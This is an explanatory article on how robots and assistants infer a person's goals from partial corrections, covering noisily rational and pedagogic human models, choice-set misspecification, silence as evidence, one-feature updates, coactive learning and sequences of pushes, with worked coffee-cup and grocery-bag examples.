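# Interpreting incomplete feedback that the human plans to finish later

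## What an unfinished correction tells a learner

Robots, chat assistants and other machines that work for people often start with a wrong or incomplete specification of what the person wants. Reward learning is the study of how machines can use demonstrations, pushes, instructions and praise as evidence about a goal that only the person knows. Much of this evidence is partial feedback, which conveys only part of what the person wants. Someone may fix one thing and leave another for later, or never get round to it, so the learner needs a rule for how much to infer from what the person left out.

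A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk. It holds the cup higher than its owner likes, and its path runs close to an open laptop, perhaps too close for her. She can fix one thing per push, and her first push lowers the cup. What should the robot now believe about the laptop?

Both halves of the scene have counterparts in the laboratory. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes a study in which ten people physically corrected a robot arm during three household tasks: keeping a cup upright, bringing it closer to the table, and steering around a laptop instead of over it. Under the usual control method, the arm gives way like a spring when someone pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go, so the push doesn't change the plan. The researchers argued that a person would not have pushed if the plan had been right. When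 they let the arm learn from pushes during the task, participants got the behaviour they wanted sooner and with less effort. This shows that a push carries information, but how much, and about what, depends on assumptions about the person pushing.

### Rewards, choices and beliefs

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, whose running example includes a coffee mug carried too far above a table, write it as a weighted sum with a charge for effort:

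reward = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ is a list of measurable features, such as height above the table or distance from the laptop, and θ is the list of weights the owner puts on them. The last term grows with the force u of her push, because she would prefer not to have to push at all. The robot can measure the features but has no access to the weights. It therefore keeps a probability for each candidate wish and revises those probabilities with Bayes' rule:

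P(wish | push) = P(push | wish) × P(wish) / P(push)

The left side is the posterior. P(wish) is the probability of the wish before the push, and P(push) is the numerator summed over all candidate wishes. Nearly all the difficulty is in P(push | wish), the chance that a person with a given wish would make this push. An assumption about that chance is called a human model.

The standard human model is the noisily rational human, who picks better options more often but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it in this form:

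P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

The person picks option c, r is her reward function, and β sets how reliably she picks well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option. C is the choice set, the options the learner believes she was choosing among. Jeon and colleagues show that one formula covers comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even the off switch, provided that the designer supplies the right choice set and a way of translating each option into robot behaviour. The choice set is obvious when an experimenter shows someone two videos and asks which is better. But when someone pushes a robot arm, the designer has to guess the alternatives, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

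There is a second human model. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, separate a literal human, who simply pursues the goal, from a pedagogic human, who picks what to show so that the learner will infer the right thing. A literal robot assumes the first sort of person and a pedagogic robot assumes the second. In its barest form the pedagogic model is

P(c | wish) ∝ the literal robot's posterior for that wish after seeing c

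so the person favours whatever would best inform a literal robot. People usually want to get the job done while they teach, and for their experiments Milli and Dragan used a blend in which the person earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus for improving the literal robot's belief.

### One push, four answers

The cup example is simple enough to work through by hand with made-up numbers. Suppose the owner wants one of two things, equally likely at the outset: "lower only" or "lower and move away". A change she wants is worth 1, a change she does not want is worth −1, and β is 2.

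Suppose first that the robot's choice set contains all the finished paths. The owner could have left the path alone, lowered it, moved it away from the laptop, or done both. The formula then gives these chances:

| Option | Reward if "lower only" | Chance she picks it | Reward if "lower and move away" | Chance she picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 10.5% | 0 | 1.4% |
| Lower | 1 | 77.6% | 1 | 10.5% |
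| Away | −1 | 1.4% | 1 | 10.5% |
| Both | 0 | 10.5% | 2 | 77.6% |

She lowered the cup. Applying Bayes' rule to 77.6 and 10.5 raises the probability of "lower only" from 50% to 88%. Although the push had nothing to do with the laptop, it makes the robot much more confident that the laptop does not matter. The robot reasons that an owner who wanted both changes would probably have made both.

A pedagogic robot assumes the owner weights each option by exp(β × reward) multiplied by the probability a literal robot would then assign to her true wish. If she wants the cup away from the laptop, "lower" alone leaves half the job undone and also misleads the robot, so her chance of picking it drops from 10.5% to 1.6%. For an owner who wants only the height changed, the chance rises to 86.5%. The posterior for "lower only" is now 98%, but this increase depends on combining reward with teaching. With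 the teaching formula alone, it stays at 88%, because "leave" and "lower" would signal the same wish equally well. If the owner was not teaching, the extra confidence is unjustified. Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human.

Both calculations include an option the owner did not have. She can fix only one thing per push, so she could do nothing, lower the cup, or move it away. An owner who wants only the height changed picks "lower" 87% of the time. One who wants both changes picks it 47% of the time, because either push is equally useful to her. The posterior that she wants only the height changed is therefore 65%. With finished paths, raising β, which makes the owner more reliable, can bring the robot as close to certainty as one likes. With single fixes, the posterior can never pass two thirds, because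 even a flawless owner who wants both changes starts with the height half the time.

She may not start with height half the time. If people always fix height first, because a high cup looks more alarming or because the arm is easier to push down than sideways, both kinds of owner make the same first push and the posterior stays at 50%. The robot has learned that the cup should be lower, which both wishes already implied, and nothing about the laptop.

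Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person chose from. Their example is a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. In simulations on small grids with patches of lava, they gave the simulated person one set of possible routes and the robot another, then compared the robot's conclusions with those it would have reached using the person's set.

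Choice sets that were too large tended to leave the robot less confident than it should have been, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that erring towards a large set may be the more benign mistake. In the cup example, however, the oversized set makes the robot too confident (88% where 65% was warranted), because the extra option is exactly what an owner with the larger wish would have picked. One of their own tests comes closer to this situation. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, while the robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot therefore treated a route she had never considered as one she had rejected, and inferred a badly wrong reward function. In the worst cases, the two sets overlapped only in part and the person's best available route was the worst one in the robot's set, so the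 robot concluded that she was seeking out lava, the opposite of the truth. These tests used toy grids and simulated people, so the size of the losses means little elsewhere, but the mechanism applies directly to someone who can make only one correction at a time.

### When the pushing stops

The robot does not have to make up its mind at the first push. It keeps moving, and the owner either pushes again or leaves it alone. Start from 50%, the case in which the push was uninformative about the laptop. Suppose that an owner who wants more pushes again with chance 1/2 in each second, and that a satisfied owner never does. Three quiet seconds then have probability 1/8 under "lower and move away" and probability 1 under "lower only":

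P(lower only | three quiet seconds) = 1 / (1 + 1/8) = 8/9, or about 89%

Each second without another push doubles the odds. The robot learns slightly more from the person stopping than from the push itself if the choice set contained every finished path, and much more if it contained only single fixes. A learner that settles its beliefs at the moment of contact misses this evidence. Waiting is also risky, since the cup may reach the laptop before the three seconds are up.

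That silence can count as evidence follows from the idea of a choice set. Jeon and colleagues treat the off switch as a choice between switching the robot off and doing nothing, so a person who does nothing has also chosen. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a method for training robots from occasional human takeovers, build a learner on this: when the person does not step in, they argue, the robot's actions were already good enough. They model the chance of stepping in as

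P(step in) = Φ(value of what she would do − value she expects from the robot − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of intervening. The formula shows how fragile the 89% is. For an owner who wants the cup moved away, the gap between the two values is 1, and an effort of c = 1 gives the chance of 1/2 assumed above. Raise the effort to 2 and she steps in with chance 16% per second. Three quiet seconds then take the robot only from 50% to 63%. The middle term matters as well, since it concerns what she expects the robot to do. An owner who trusts the arm to steer round the laptop by itself has no gap to close, and she stays quiet while still wanting the cup kept away.

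In four simulated tasks, the method of Korkmaz and Bıyık matched or beat five alternatives. The simulated people in those tests, however, intervened according to the same formula the learner assumed. Real people seem to follow a different rule. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight participants supervising a simulated robot through three manipulation tasks, about 200,000 time steps in all. The robot's action at the moment of a takeover was, on average, about as good as its actions when nobody intervened. The takeovers differed in that progress towards the goal had stalled or reversed just beforehand. The corrections were also worse than full demonstrations of the same kind of task.

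This complicates the cup example. An owner who steps in when progress stalls may say nothing about the laptop as long as the coffee is visibly getting closer to her, so her silence is evidence of little more than progress. The study was a small pilot with eight people, and the robot's score depended only on eventual success, so it leaves open how people supervise a robot when they have a preference about its route. It is still the best available reason not to assume a chance of 1/2 per second and trust the answer.

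With praise and criticism, silence can even change sign. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, had people train virtual agents by rewarding or punishing single actions, and wrote down the chance of no response at all:

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

μ₊ is the chance that the trainer stays silent after an action she judges right, μ₋ is the same for an action she judges wrong, and ε is the chance that she misjudges. Take a trainer who nearly always praises and rarely punishes, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and, for illustration, ε = 0.1. Silence then follows 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones, so a quiet trainer lowers an even chance that the action was right to 18%. Swap the two μ values and the same silence raises it to 82%. If they are equal, silence is worthless as evidence.

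Across two of their online studies, Loftin and colleagues counted 125 training sessions in which people mostly praised right actions and ignored wrong ones, 93 in which they responded to both, 6 in which they mostly punished, and 3 in which they rarely responded. The cup's owner, who touches the arm only to correct it, behaves like the trainers who mostly punished. That does not make her unusual, since a push expresses objection more naturally than praise. But it does mean that a rule for reading silence learned from one channel may be backwards in another. Loftin and colleagues tried one remedy, which is to have the learner estimate the trainer's habits as it learns.

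Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) report a result in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that seems to conflict with this. Their 26 volunteers judged recorded moves in the video game Pac-Man and stayed silent about 30% of the time. A learner that took silence as approval did better than one that took it as disapproval, even when the teachers had been told beforehand that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the recorded moves were already better than random play, and an artificial set of judgements that approved every move also did better than one that condemned every move. So the gain may have come as much from the quality of the moves as from what the teachers meant by their silence.

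*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a method for training a language model on its past exchanges with users, in which the model itself judges whether a user's reply was positive or negative feedback. The instructions for that judgement include the hint that a user who moves on to the next stage is giving positive feedback. That will often be right, but a user who plans to come back to the problem later also moves on.

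### Why the owner left the laptop out

So far we have assumed that the owner knows what she thinks about the laptop. People leave things out for at least three reasons, and each changes a different part of the calculation.

A person may be unable to express a whole correction at once. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) start with a person who can guide only one of a robot's two arms at a time, and remark that "not everything can be fixed at once". To avoid overestimating the person's options, the learner should consider only what a single push can do. Verbal corrections are less limited but can also be incomplete. *LiveAsset* (2026), which deals with software agents that learn from users' corrections, notes that a correction may identify something wrong without stating the desired result.

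Or she may mean to continue. Li and colleagues object that earlier methods interpret each correction without considering those the person has already made or is "planning to provide". The learner then needs some idea of which things people fix first and how long they usually wait before the next correction. *UserBench* (2025), a test environment for AI agents that help plan trips, simulates a user who starts with basic details and reveals further preferences when the agent asks about the right thing, or after several turns without progress.

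The remaining possibility is that she has not yet worked out the rest. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models a user's intent at each turn as the set of requirements she has formed so far, surrounded by refinements she might adopt if something brought them up. She can ask only for requirements she has already formed. Her intent changes only if the assistant's reply touches on one of the refinements, which she may then recognise as something she wants. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) draws on the same view from cognitive science, that people construct their goals while someone is asking about them. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for agents that work with users, includes "triggered" preferences, which do not exist until the agent reveals the relevant facts, so direct questions cannot draw them out.

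Silence is weakest as evidence in this last case. An owner who has not noticed the laptop will not push the cup away from it, whatever she would want if she looked. Three quiet seconds are then certain under both wishes, so the robot should stay at 50%. Usually the robot cannot tell whether she has noticed. If it gives that an even chance and keeps the other assumptions, three quiet seconds raise the probability of "lower only" to 64% instead of 89%, and no amount of further silence can raise it past two thirds. An owner who has not seen the laptop would honestly answer no to a general question such as "anything else?", so the robot would have to mention the laptop.

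## A robot arm corrected one feature at a time

With only two possible wishes for the cup and the laptop, a robot can list every option and compare them all. A real arm has seven joints, the weights in its reward function can take any value, and the owner may let go within seconds, so the robot needs a shortcut to learn while she is still correcting it. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed one and reported the ten-person study described earlier. Later researchers have kept the core of this method and changed what the robot assumes about the person.

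### From a push to a change in weights

The robot first turns the force into a path. A push acts at one moment, but the owner presumably does not want a cup that dips for an instant and then springs back. So the robot bends its whole planned path in the direction of the force:

ξ_h = ξ_r + m A⁻¹U

Here ξ_r is the planned path, a list of positions, or waypoints, and ξ_h is the robot's updated estimate of the path the owner intended. U holds the force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other times, m sets how far a given force moves the path, and the matrix A links each waypoint to its neighbours. In a path with five waypoints between a fixed start and end, a push might move the middle one down by 3 centimetres. With the kind of matrix Losey and colleagues used in 2021, the waypoints on either side of it would drop by 2 centimetres and the outer two by 1.

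The robot then adds up each feature along the old path and along the bent one. Writing Φ for these totals, it computes the difference and shifts its weights by a fraction of it:

ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)

θ_new = θ_old + η ΔΦ

η is a small positive number, the learning rate. If the bent path has more of some feature than the planned one, the weight on that feature goes up. The robot replans with the new weights, so its behaviour also changes on stretches of the path that the owner has not touched. In one simulation by Losey and colleagues, the person wanted the coffee kept away from a laptop. A robot that learned in this way followed the desired path unaided after four corrections. One that only bent its path, without changing its weights, needed more corrections and more effort.

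The update rule comes from the noisily rational human, with two simplifications. That model's formula has a sum over every option, and no robot can add up every possible path in real time, so Bajcsy and colleagues approximated the sum around the robot's own path, which leaves

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ · ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The second simplification is that the robot keeps only the most probable set of weights instead of a probability for every set. It starts from a bell curve centred on its current weights, so after a push it looks for the θ that maximises

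θ · ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2η

(The λ term drops out because it does not depend on θ.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule.

The first simplification changes how the robot treats an unfinished correction. In the earlier calculation with finished paths, the robot counted the missing second change as evidence that the laptop did not matter. Here it compares the bent path only with its own original path. If she pushes straight down and the distance to the laptop stays the same, the difference for that feature is zero and the laptop weight does not change. But the robot keeps no measure of uncertainty about that weight, so with a weight of zero it plans exactly the path it would plan if it had established that she did not care about the laptop.

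It also learns nothing from the seconds after a push when the person doesn't push again, because it updates only in response to a push. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses this evidence through a model that predicts, at each time step, how likely a person is to correct the robot. Earlier methods usually assumed that corrections become exponentially more likely as the robot's behaviour gets worse. The newer model also includes features of the robot's motion, such as its velocity, because these may influence when people step in.

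Losey and colleagues tested how much the simplifications reduced performance on a problem small enough to solve more fully, a point moving in a plane with one unknown weight. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with the ideal path. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumed, normalised regret was 0.55 for a robot that kept full probabilities and 0.62 for one that used the shortcut. The difference is small, but with only one unknown weight, the test could not measure the effect of discarding uncertainty about a second one.

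### Four units down, one unit sideways

People cannot push a robot arm with much precision. Suppose the robot tracks how low the cup is and how far it is from the laptop, both weights start at 0, and η is 0.1. The owner pushes the arm down, which lowers the path by 4 units but also brings the cup 1 unit closer to the laptop.

| Feature | Change along the path | Weight after the full update | Weight after the one-feature update |
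|---|---|---|---|
| How low the cup is | +4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Distance from the laptop | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |

After the full update, the robot prefers paths closer to the laptop, which neither of the owner's two possible wishes included. If she was going to move the cup away with her next push, she now has to push it farther. For example, if the right weight on distance is 0.2, she would have to push the cup 2 units away starting from a weight of 0, but 3 units starting from −0.1.

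CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, introduced a paper by Bajcsy, Dragan and two researchers at Rice University that addresses this fault. Its title, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, sums up the remedy, and Losey and colleagues later set out the method in full. They assume that at any moment the person means to change a single feature, and that the other changes are accidents. For each feature i, the robot should work out J_i, the direction in which the features of its best path would move if only the weight on i changed. It then scores how well the push fits each direction:

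P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

Computing J_i takes too long during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing one weight mainly changes its own feature. Under this assumption, the robot only has to find the feature that changed most and update that feature's weight by η times the change, leaving the other weights as they were.

This suits an owner who corrects one feature and means to come back for the rest. She can also switch features partway through the task, because the robot chooses which feature to learn about again at every time step. The rule works against her when she means to correct two features at once. If she steers the cup diagonally, 4 units down and 3 units away from the laptop, the robot learns only from the downward movement and ignores the movement away from the laptop.

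The choice of units also affects which weight the robot updates. Suppose the robot measured height in decimetres and distance from the laptop in centimetres. A push that lowered the cup by 4 centimetres and brought it 1 centimetre nearer the laptop would register as changes of 0.4 and 1, so the robot would wrongly update the weight for distance. Losey and colleagues prevent this by scaling their features to equal sensitivity, which is easier for height and tilt than for features such as height and politeness.

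In simulation, the advantage of the one-feature rule depended on how clumsy the person was. When the simulated person corrected the arm perfectly, the two rules produced the same behaviour. Losey and colleagues then simulated someone who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards her own body. Over 100 runs, she corrected the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps under the full update and 3.56 under the one-feature rule. Much of the extra correction under the full update went into undoing what she had taught the robot by accident.

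### Twelve people and two tasks

The ten people in the 2017 study had only one thing to correct in each task, so the robot could not attribute a push to the wrong feature. On a seven-point scale for understanding what they wanted, they gave the learning robot 5.1 and the robot that returned to its old path 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode".

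For their second study, Losey and colleagues recruited twelve people from the Berkeley community, eleven of them with technical backgrounds and none with experience of that robot. The arm took a cup from the participant and placed it on a table. Its reward function weighted three features: the length of the path, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup. In the first task, the robot carried the cup too high but had the right weight for tilt. In the second, it also held the cup at the wrong angle, and all its weights were wrong. Each participant did both tasks with both update rules.

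The researchers showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, and told them which rule the robot was using, but did not tell them to correct one thing at a time. They compared the learned weights with the true ones, counted updates that went in the wrong direction, and recorded how hard and how long participants pushed.

| Measure | Only the height weight wrong | All weights wrong |
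|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One-feature rule better |
| Final error in tilt | One-feature rule better | One-feature rule better |
| Final error in height | Full update better | One-feature rule better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with the one-feature rule | Fewer with the one-feature rule |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

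When everything was wrong, the one-feature rule gave better final weights. When only the height was wrong, it protected the tilt weight, which was already right, but left the height less accurate than the full update did. This may be because a downward push often also tilts the cup. Whenever the tilt changed more than the height, the one-feature rule would have discarded the information about height that the full update would have kept.

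Participants also felt that the one-feature robot was better at learning what they meant and left them fewer mistakes to undo. But they did not feel more successful at teaching it the task, and the arm's paths were about equally good overall under the two rules. The benefit was mainly in what the robot had learned by the end, which would matter more for the next cup than for the current one.

The study is a limited guide to unfinished corrections because participants had seen the whole desired path before they touched the arm, so they already knew what they wanted. They also knew how the robot would interpret a push. If they knew it attended to one feature at a time, they had a reason to correct one feature at a time, and the study cannot separate the merits of the rule from that adjustment. An owner who has never heard of either rule might push differently.

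### Corrections that only have to be an improvement

The one-feature rule adds an assumption about the person, but a learner can also assume much less. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) starts from web search and film recommendations, where a user who skips the first result and clicks the fourth has shown the system a better ranking without showing it the best one. In each round, the system presents an option, y, and the user responds with a better one, ȳ. Shivaswamy and Joachims picture the user as choosing roughly the best option from the subset she has in view. That subset is a choice set, but the learner cannot get it wrong because it does not need to know what the set contains.

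They found some support for the assumption in a study of 16 students who answered questions with Google. When the researchers moved the results a student had clicked to the top of the list, the new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the remaining queries, nothing had changed.

To prove that a system can learn from such feedback, they need to say how much better ȳ is. Let U be the user's utility and y* the best possible response. Feedback is strictly α-informative if

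U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α (U(y*) − U(y)), with α above 0 and at most 1

So α is the share of the possible improvement that a correction is sure to deliver. Suppose the owner of the coffee wants both changes and values each at 1. Her first push gains 1 out of a possible 2, so α is one half. If ten equally important things were wrong and she fixed one, α would be a tenth. This definition covers partial feedback without special treatment.

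The learning algorithm, the preference perceptron, is the full update again with a learning rate of 1:

w_new = w_old + φ(ȳ) − φ(y)

Here w is the list of weights. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on the average regret over T rounds:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) Σ s_t

w* is the true list of weights, R is the greatest length a feature list can have, and s_t is the amount by which the correction in round t falls short of the α condition. The proof for the first term is short:

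1. The system always presents its current favourite, so by its current weights a correction never looks like an improvement. This limits how fast the list of weights can grow, and after T rounds its length is at most 2R√T.
2. Multiplying the learned weights by the true ones gives the sum of all the improvements the user has made.
3. That product cannot exceed the two lengths multiplied together, so the improvements add up to at most 2R√T‖w*‖.
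4. Each improvement is at least α times the regret in its round. Dividing by αT gives the limit.

Under the weaker assumption, it takes more rounds to guarantee the same average regret. Let R and ‖w*‖ both be 1, so that the regret in any round is at most 2. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.2 then takes 100 rounds if every correction is perfect, 400 if α is 0.5, and 10,000 if α is 0.1. No algorithm can make average regret fall faster than 1/√T in general, since Shivaswamy and Joachims construct a case in which this is the best possible rate even with perfect corrections. In their simulations, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 increased regret by much less than the factor of ten in the bound. In web search, this was partly because the simulated users often improved the ranking by more than α required.

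Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, tested the idea on two robots, one doing household chores and the other working at a grocery checkout. A user could pick a better path from a ranked list or move a single bad waypoint. They compared the coactive learner with one that took every correction to be the best possible path, and so overfit to partial feedback. They scored both learners on how well they ranked paths that experts had rated, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, with 1 as a perfect score. The coactive learner scored 0.89 on the grocery tasks and 0.85 on the household tasks, while the other scored 0.45 and 0.54. Jain and colleagues attribute the gap to the contradictory examples that accumulate when a learner treats every small improvement as ideal, but the two learners also used different training procedures,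 so that assumption may not account for all of it.

They also asked five people to train the grocery robot and two to train the household one until they were satisfied with each task. On average, people picked a better path about three times and moved a waypoint about twice, and the grocery tasks took about five and a half minutes each. With five rounds and α at one half, the theorem bounds average regret at 1.79 out of 2, which guarantees very little, so the case for using the method with a person who will give five corrections depends on experiments like this one.

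Coactive learning tolerates the accidental movement towards the laptop. A push that lowers the arm by 4 units and brings it 1 unit closer to the laptop is still an improvement unless each unit of distance matters more than four times as much to her as each unit of height. The perceptron learns the wrong sign for the laptop, and later corrections fix it. But the guarantee covers the average over many rounds, and she may care more about the next trip past the laptop.

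It also depends on her coming back. Suppose she lowers the cup and then stops correcting, although moving it away is still worth 1 to her. Each round then has a possible gain of 1 and an actual gain of 0, so s_t equals α. Dividing by α adds 1 to the limit for each such round, which is exactly what she loses in that round. The learner can wait as long as necessary for the second correction, but if it never comes, the learner can't tell whether she is satisfied or has given up.

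### Pushes about something the robot does not track

All these methods assume that the robot's list of features includes whatever the person is trying to change. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes the arm away from her body. The robot tracks height above the table but not distance from people. Her push happens to lower the arm a little, so the robot infers that she wants it lower. The one-feature rule does not help, because height is the only tracked feature that changes.

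Their remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change the robot can see. Let u be the actual push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The robot estimates

β̂ = d / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where d is the number of dimensions in which a push can act. This is the β of the noisily rational human, estimated from a single push. Take a flat world with d = 2. A push of 3 units sideways and 1 unit down has a squared size of 10, while a push straight down with a squared size of 1 would have lowered the cup just as much. β̂ is then about 0.11. A push of 1 unit down with a sideways slip of 0.2 gives a β̂ of 25. In the first case, wanting the cup lower is a poor explanation of what she did.

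The robot turns β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and damps the update accordingly:

θ_new = θ_old + η q ΔΦ

The factor q lies between 0 and 1 and rises with that probability. It also depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve for both numerically. When q and η are both 0.1, a push that lowers the cup by 4 units raises the weight by 0.04 instead of 0.4.

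To learn what relevant and irrelevant pushes look like, Bobu and colleagues recorded twelve people correcting an arm that did not learn. In each run, participants used one push to adjust the arm's height, its distance from them or the tilt of the cup. The researchers then recalculated β̂ as though the robot's model included only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting. When that feature was missing, β̂ was usually close to zero, but the push still changed the included features enough that a robot treating it as relevant would learn incorrectly from it.

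They then ran a user study, also with twelve people, comparing the full update with the damped one. The cup was either too high or at the wrong angle, and the robot either did or did not have the feature that participants were trying to correct. When the feature was missing, the damped update led to significantly less regret. When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly between the two updates. Participants reported less unintended learning with the damped update but saw no difference in how well the robot completed or understood the task. They did not know how either method worked, unlike the participants in the study by Losey and colleagues, so the result is a better guide to ordinary users.

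By learning less from a puzzling push, the robot avoids a false conclusion, but it still cannot represent the woman's wish to have the arm further from her body, so her complaint remains unresolved. The method also judges each push separately, so a sideways push that clears the way for a downward one can look wasteful until the second push arrives. Li and colleagues address that problem by interpreting several pushes together.

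More recent methods let people clarify what they want in other ways. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to infer which features matter, though not how much. For example, if a user wants a robot to keep the water it is holding away from a laptop, the system can add a broader feature, such as distance from electronic devices. This adds something the user did not say and may not have meant.

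*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets the person move objects instead of the arm. The owner could slide the laptop away from the cup's path while the robot's planned motion stayed the same. Any change in the features would then come only from the object she moved, so she could not change the cup's height by accident. The robot would still have to decide how to interpret the objects she did not move.

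## Two robot arms and a grocery bag: learning from a sequence of pushes

Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards the right side of a table, where the surface is wet. Their owner wants the bag on the left, uncrushed, but she can hold only one arm at a time. When she pushes the right arm to the left, it moves closer to the other arm and squeezes the bag, which recovers its shape only when she pushes the left arm as well. Li and colleagues built their study around this problem. Her first push makes something worse, whereas the first push in the coffee example only left something out. A robot that interprets her first push by itself will conclude that she wants the bag crushed.

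### Three readings of the same pushes

Like the earlier methods, this one turns each push into a bent path, but each new push bends the path that the previous push produced:

ξ_i = ξ_{i−1} + m A⁻¹ a_i

Here ξ_0 is the robot's original plan, a_i is the force of push number i, and m and A mean the same as before. After K pushes the robot has a list of K paths, and it must calculate how probable that list is under each candidate wish θ. Li and colleagues compare three ways to do this. In each, R(ξ) is the reward of a path under θ, and γ sets how heavily effort is penalized.

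The first treats the pushes as independent, as Losey and colleagues do when they derive their update rule. The robot scores each path separately and multiplies the results:

P(ξ_i | θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_i) − γ‖ξ_i − path the robot was following‖²)

The second ignores everything except the path that the person ends up with:

P(ξ_K | θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_K) − γ‖ξ_K − ξ_0‖²)

A robot that uses this rule learns nothing until she has finished. Even then, because she can guide only one arm at a time, the arms may keep the right distance from an obstacle on some stretches of the final path and hold the bag properly on others, but never do both at once.

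The third answer, which Li and colleagues propose, gives the whole sequence a single score, the accumulated evidence:

D = Σ α^(K−i) R(ξ_i) − γ Σ ‖a_i‖²

P(ξ_1, …, ξ_K | θ) ∝ exp(D)

The number α sets how quickly earlier paths lose importance. The latest path counts in full, the one before it counts α times as much, the one before that α² times, and so on. With α = 1 they all count equally, and with α = 0 only the latest one counts. Li and colleagues include the intermediate paths because they assume that people care what happens along the way. For example, the owner would not crush the bag now to save herself a push later.

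The effort term makes pointless pushes unlikely. Because it squares the force, it also raises the probability of several small corrections relative to one large one. Two pushes of 1 unit have a total penalty of 2γ, while one push of 2 units has a penalty of 4γ.

To turn exp(D) into a probability, the robot should divide it by the total for every sequence of K pushes that she could have made. That total is too hard to compute, so Li and colleagues replace it with the score of the single best sequence:

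P(ξ_1, …, ξ_K | θ) ≈ exp(D − D*_K)

D*_K is the highest score any K pushes could have achieved if θ were her wish. A wish is therefore plausible if her pushes scored close to that maximum, even if the result is still far from what she would like. In this model, she is noisily rational and her choice set contains sequences of K pushes.

To find D*_K, the program has to choose when to push and how hard. It picks random times for the K pushes, improves the forces step by step, and keeps the best result. This takes too long to do while someone is holding the arm, so Li and colleagues run it beforehand for a number of candidate wishes and store the results.

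### The arithmetic of a squeezed bag

A small example shows what each part of the formula does. Each push moves one arm one step to the left and adds 1 to the bag's progress. The bag's shape scores 0 when the arms are the right distance apart, and 1 less for each step they are too close or too far apart. The owner pushes the right arm and then the left arm, so the features (progress, shape) are (1, −1) after the first push and (2, 0) after the second. We leave out decay and effort for now by setting α = 1 and γ = 0. The robot considers two possible wishes, "wants it intact", with weights (1, 1), and "wants it squeezed", with weights (1, −1).

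The first path earns 1 − 1 = 0 if she wants the bag intact and 1 + 1 = 2 if she wants it squeezed. A robot that compares raw rewards therefore favours "squeezed" by e², or about 7.4 to 1. The second push does not correct this, because (2, 0) earns 2 under either wish. The totals become 2 for "intact" and 4 for "squeezed", so the robot still wrongly favours "squeezed" by the same ratio.

Comparing each total with the best possible one reverses the result. An owner who wanted the bag squeezed could have earned 2 and then 4 by pushing the right arm twice.

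| Wish | Score after one push | Best possible with one push | Score after two pushes | Best possible with two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Squeezed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The robot starts with even odds on "intact" and "squeezed". After one push, neither wish has fallen short of its highest possible score, so the robot stays at 50%. This makes sense because any push to the left would have temporarily spoiled the bag's shape. After two pushes, "intact" still has its highest possible score but "squeezed" has fallen short by 2, so the odds are 7.4 to 1 for "intact", a probability of 88%.

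The same rule also works for the cup and the laptop. Lowering the cup is worth 1 under both of the owner's possible wishes, and no single push is worth more under either. The robot therefore keeps each wish at 50%, whereas the robot that compared finished paths raised "lower only" to 88%.

In the bag example, the odds come entirely from comparing the pushes with the best possible score, and linking the two pushes has no effect. A robot that judges the pushes separately, but compares each with the best single push available at that moment, again gets odds of 7.4 to 1. Under "squeezed", the first push was ideal and the second earned 2 when it could have earned 4, while under "intact" both were ideal.

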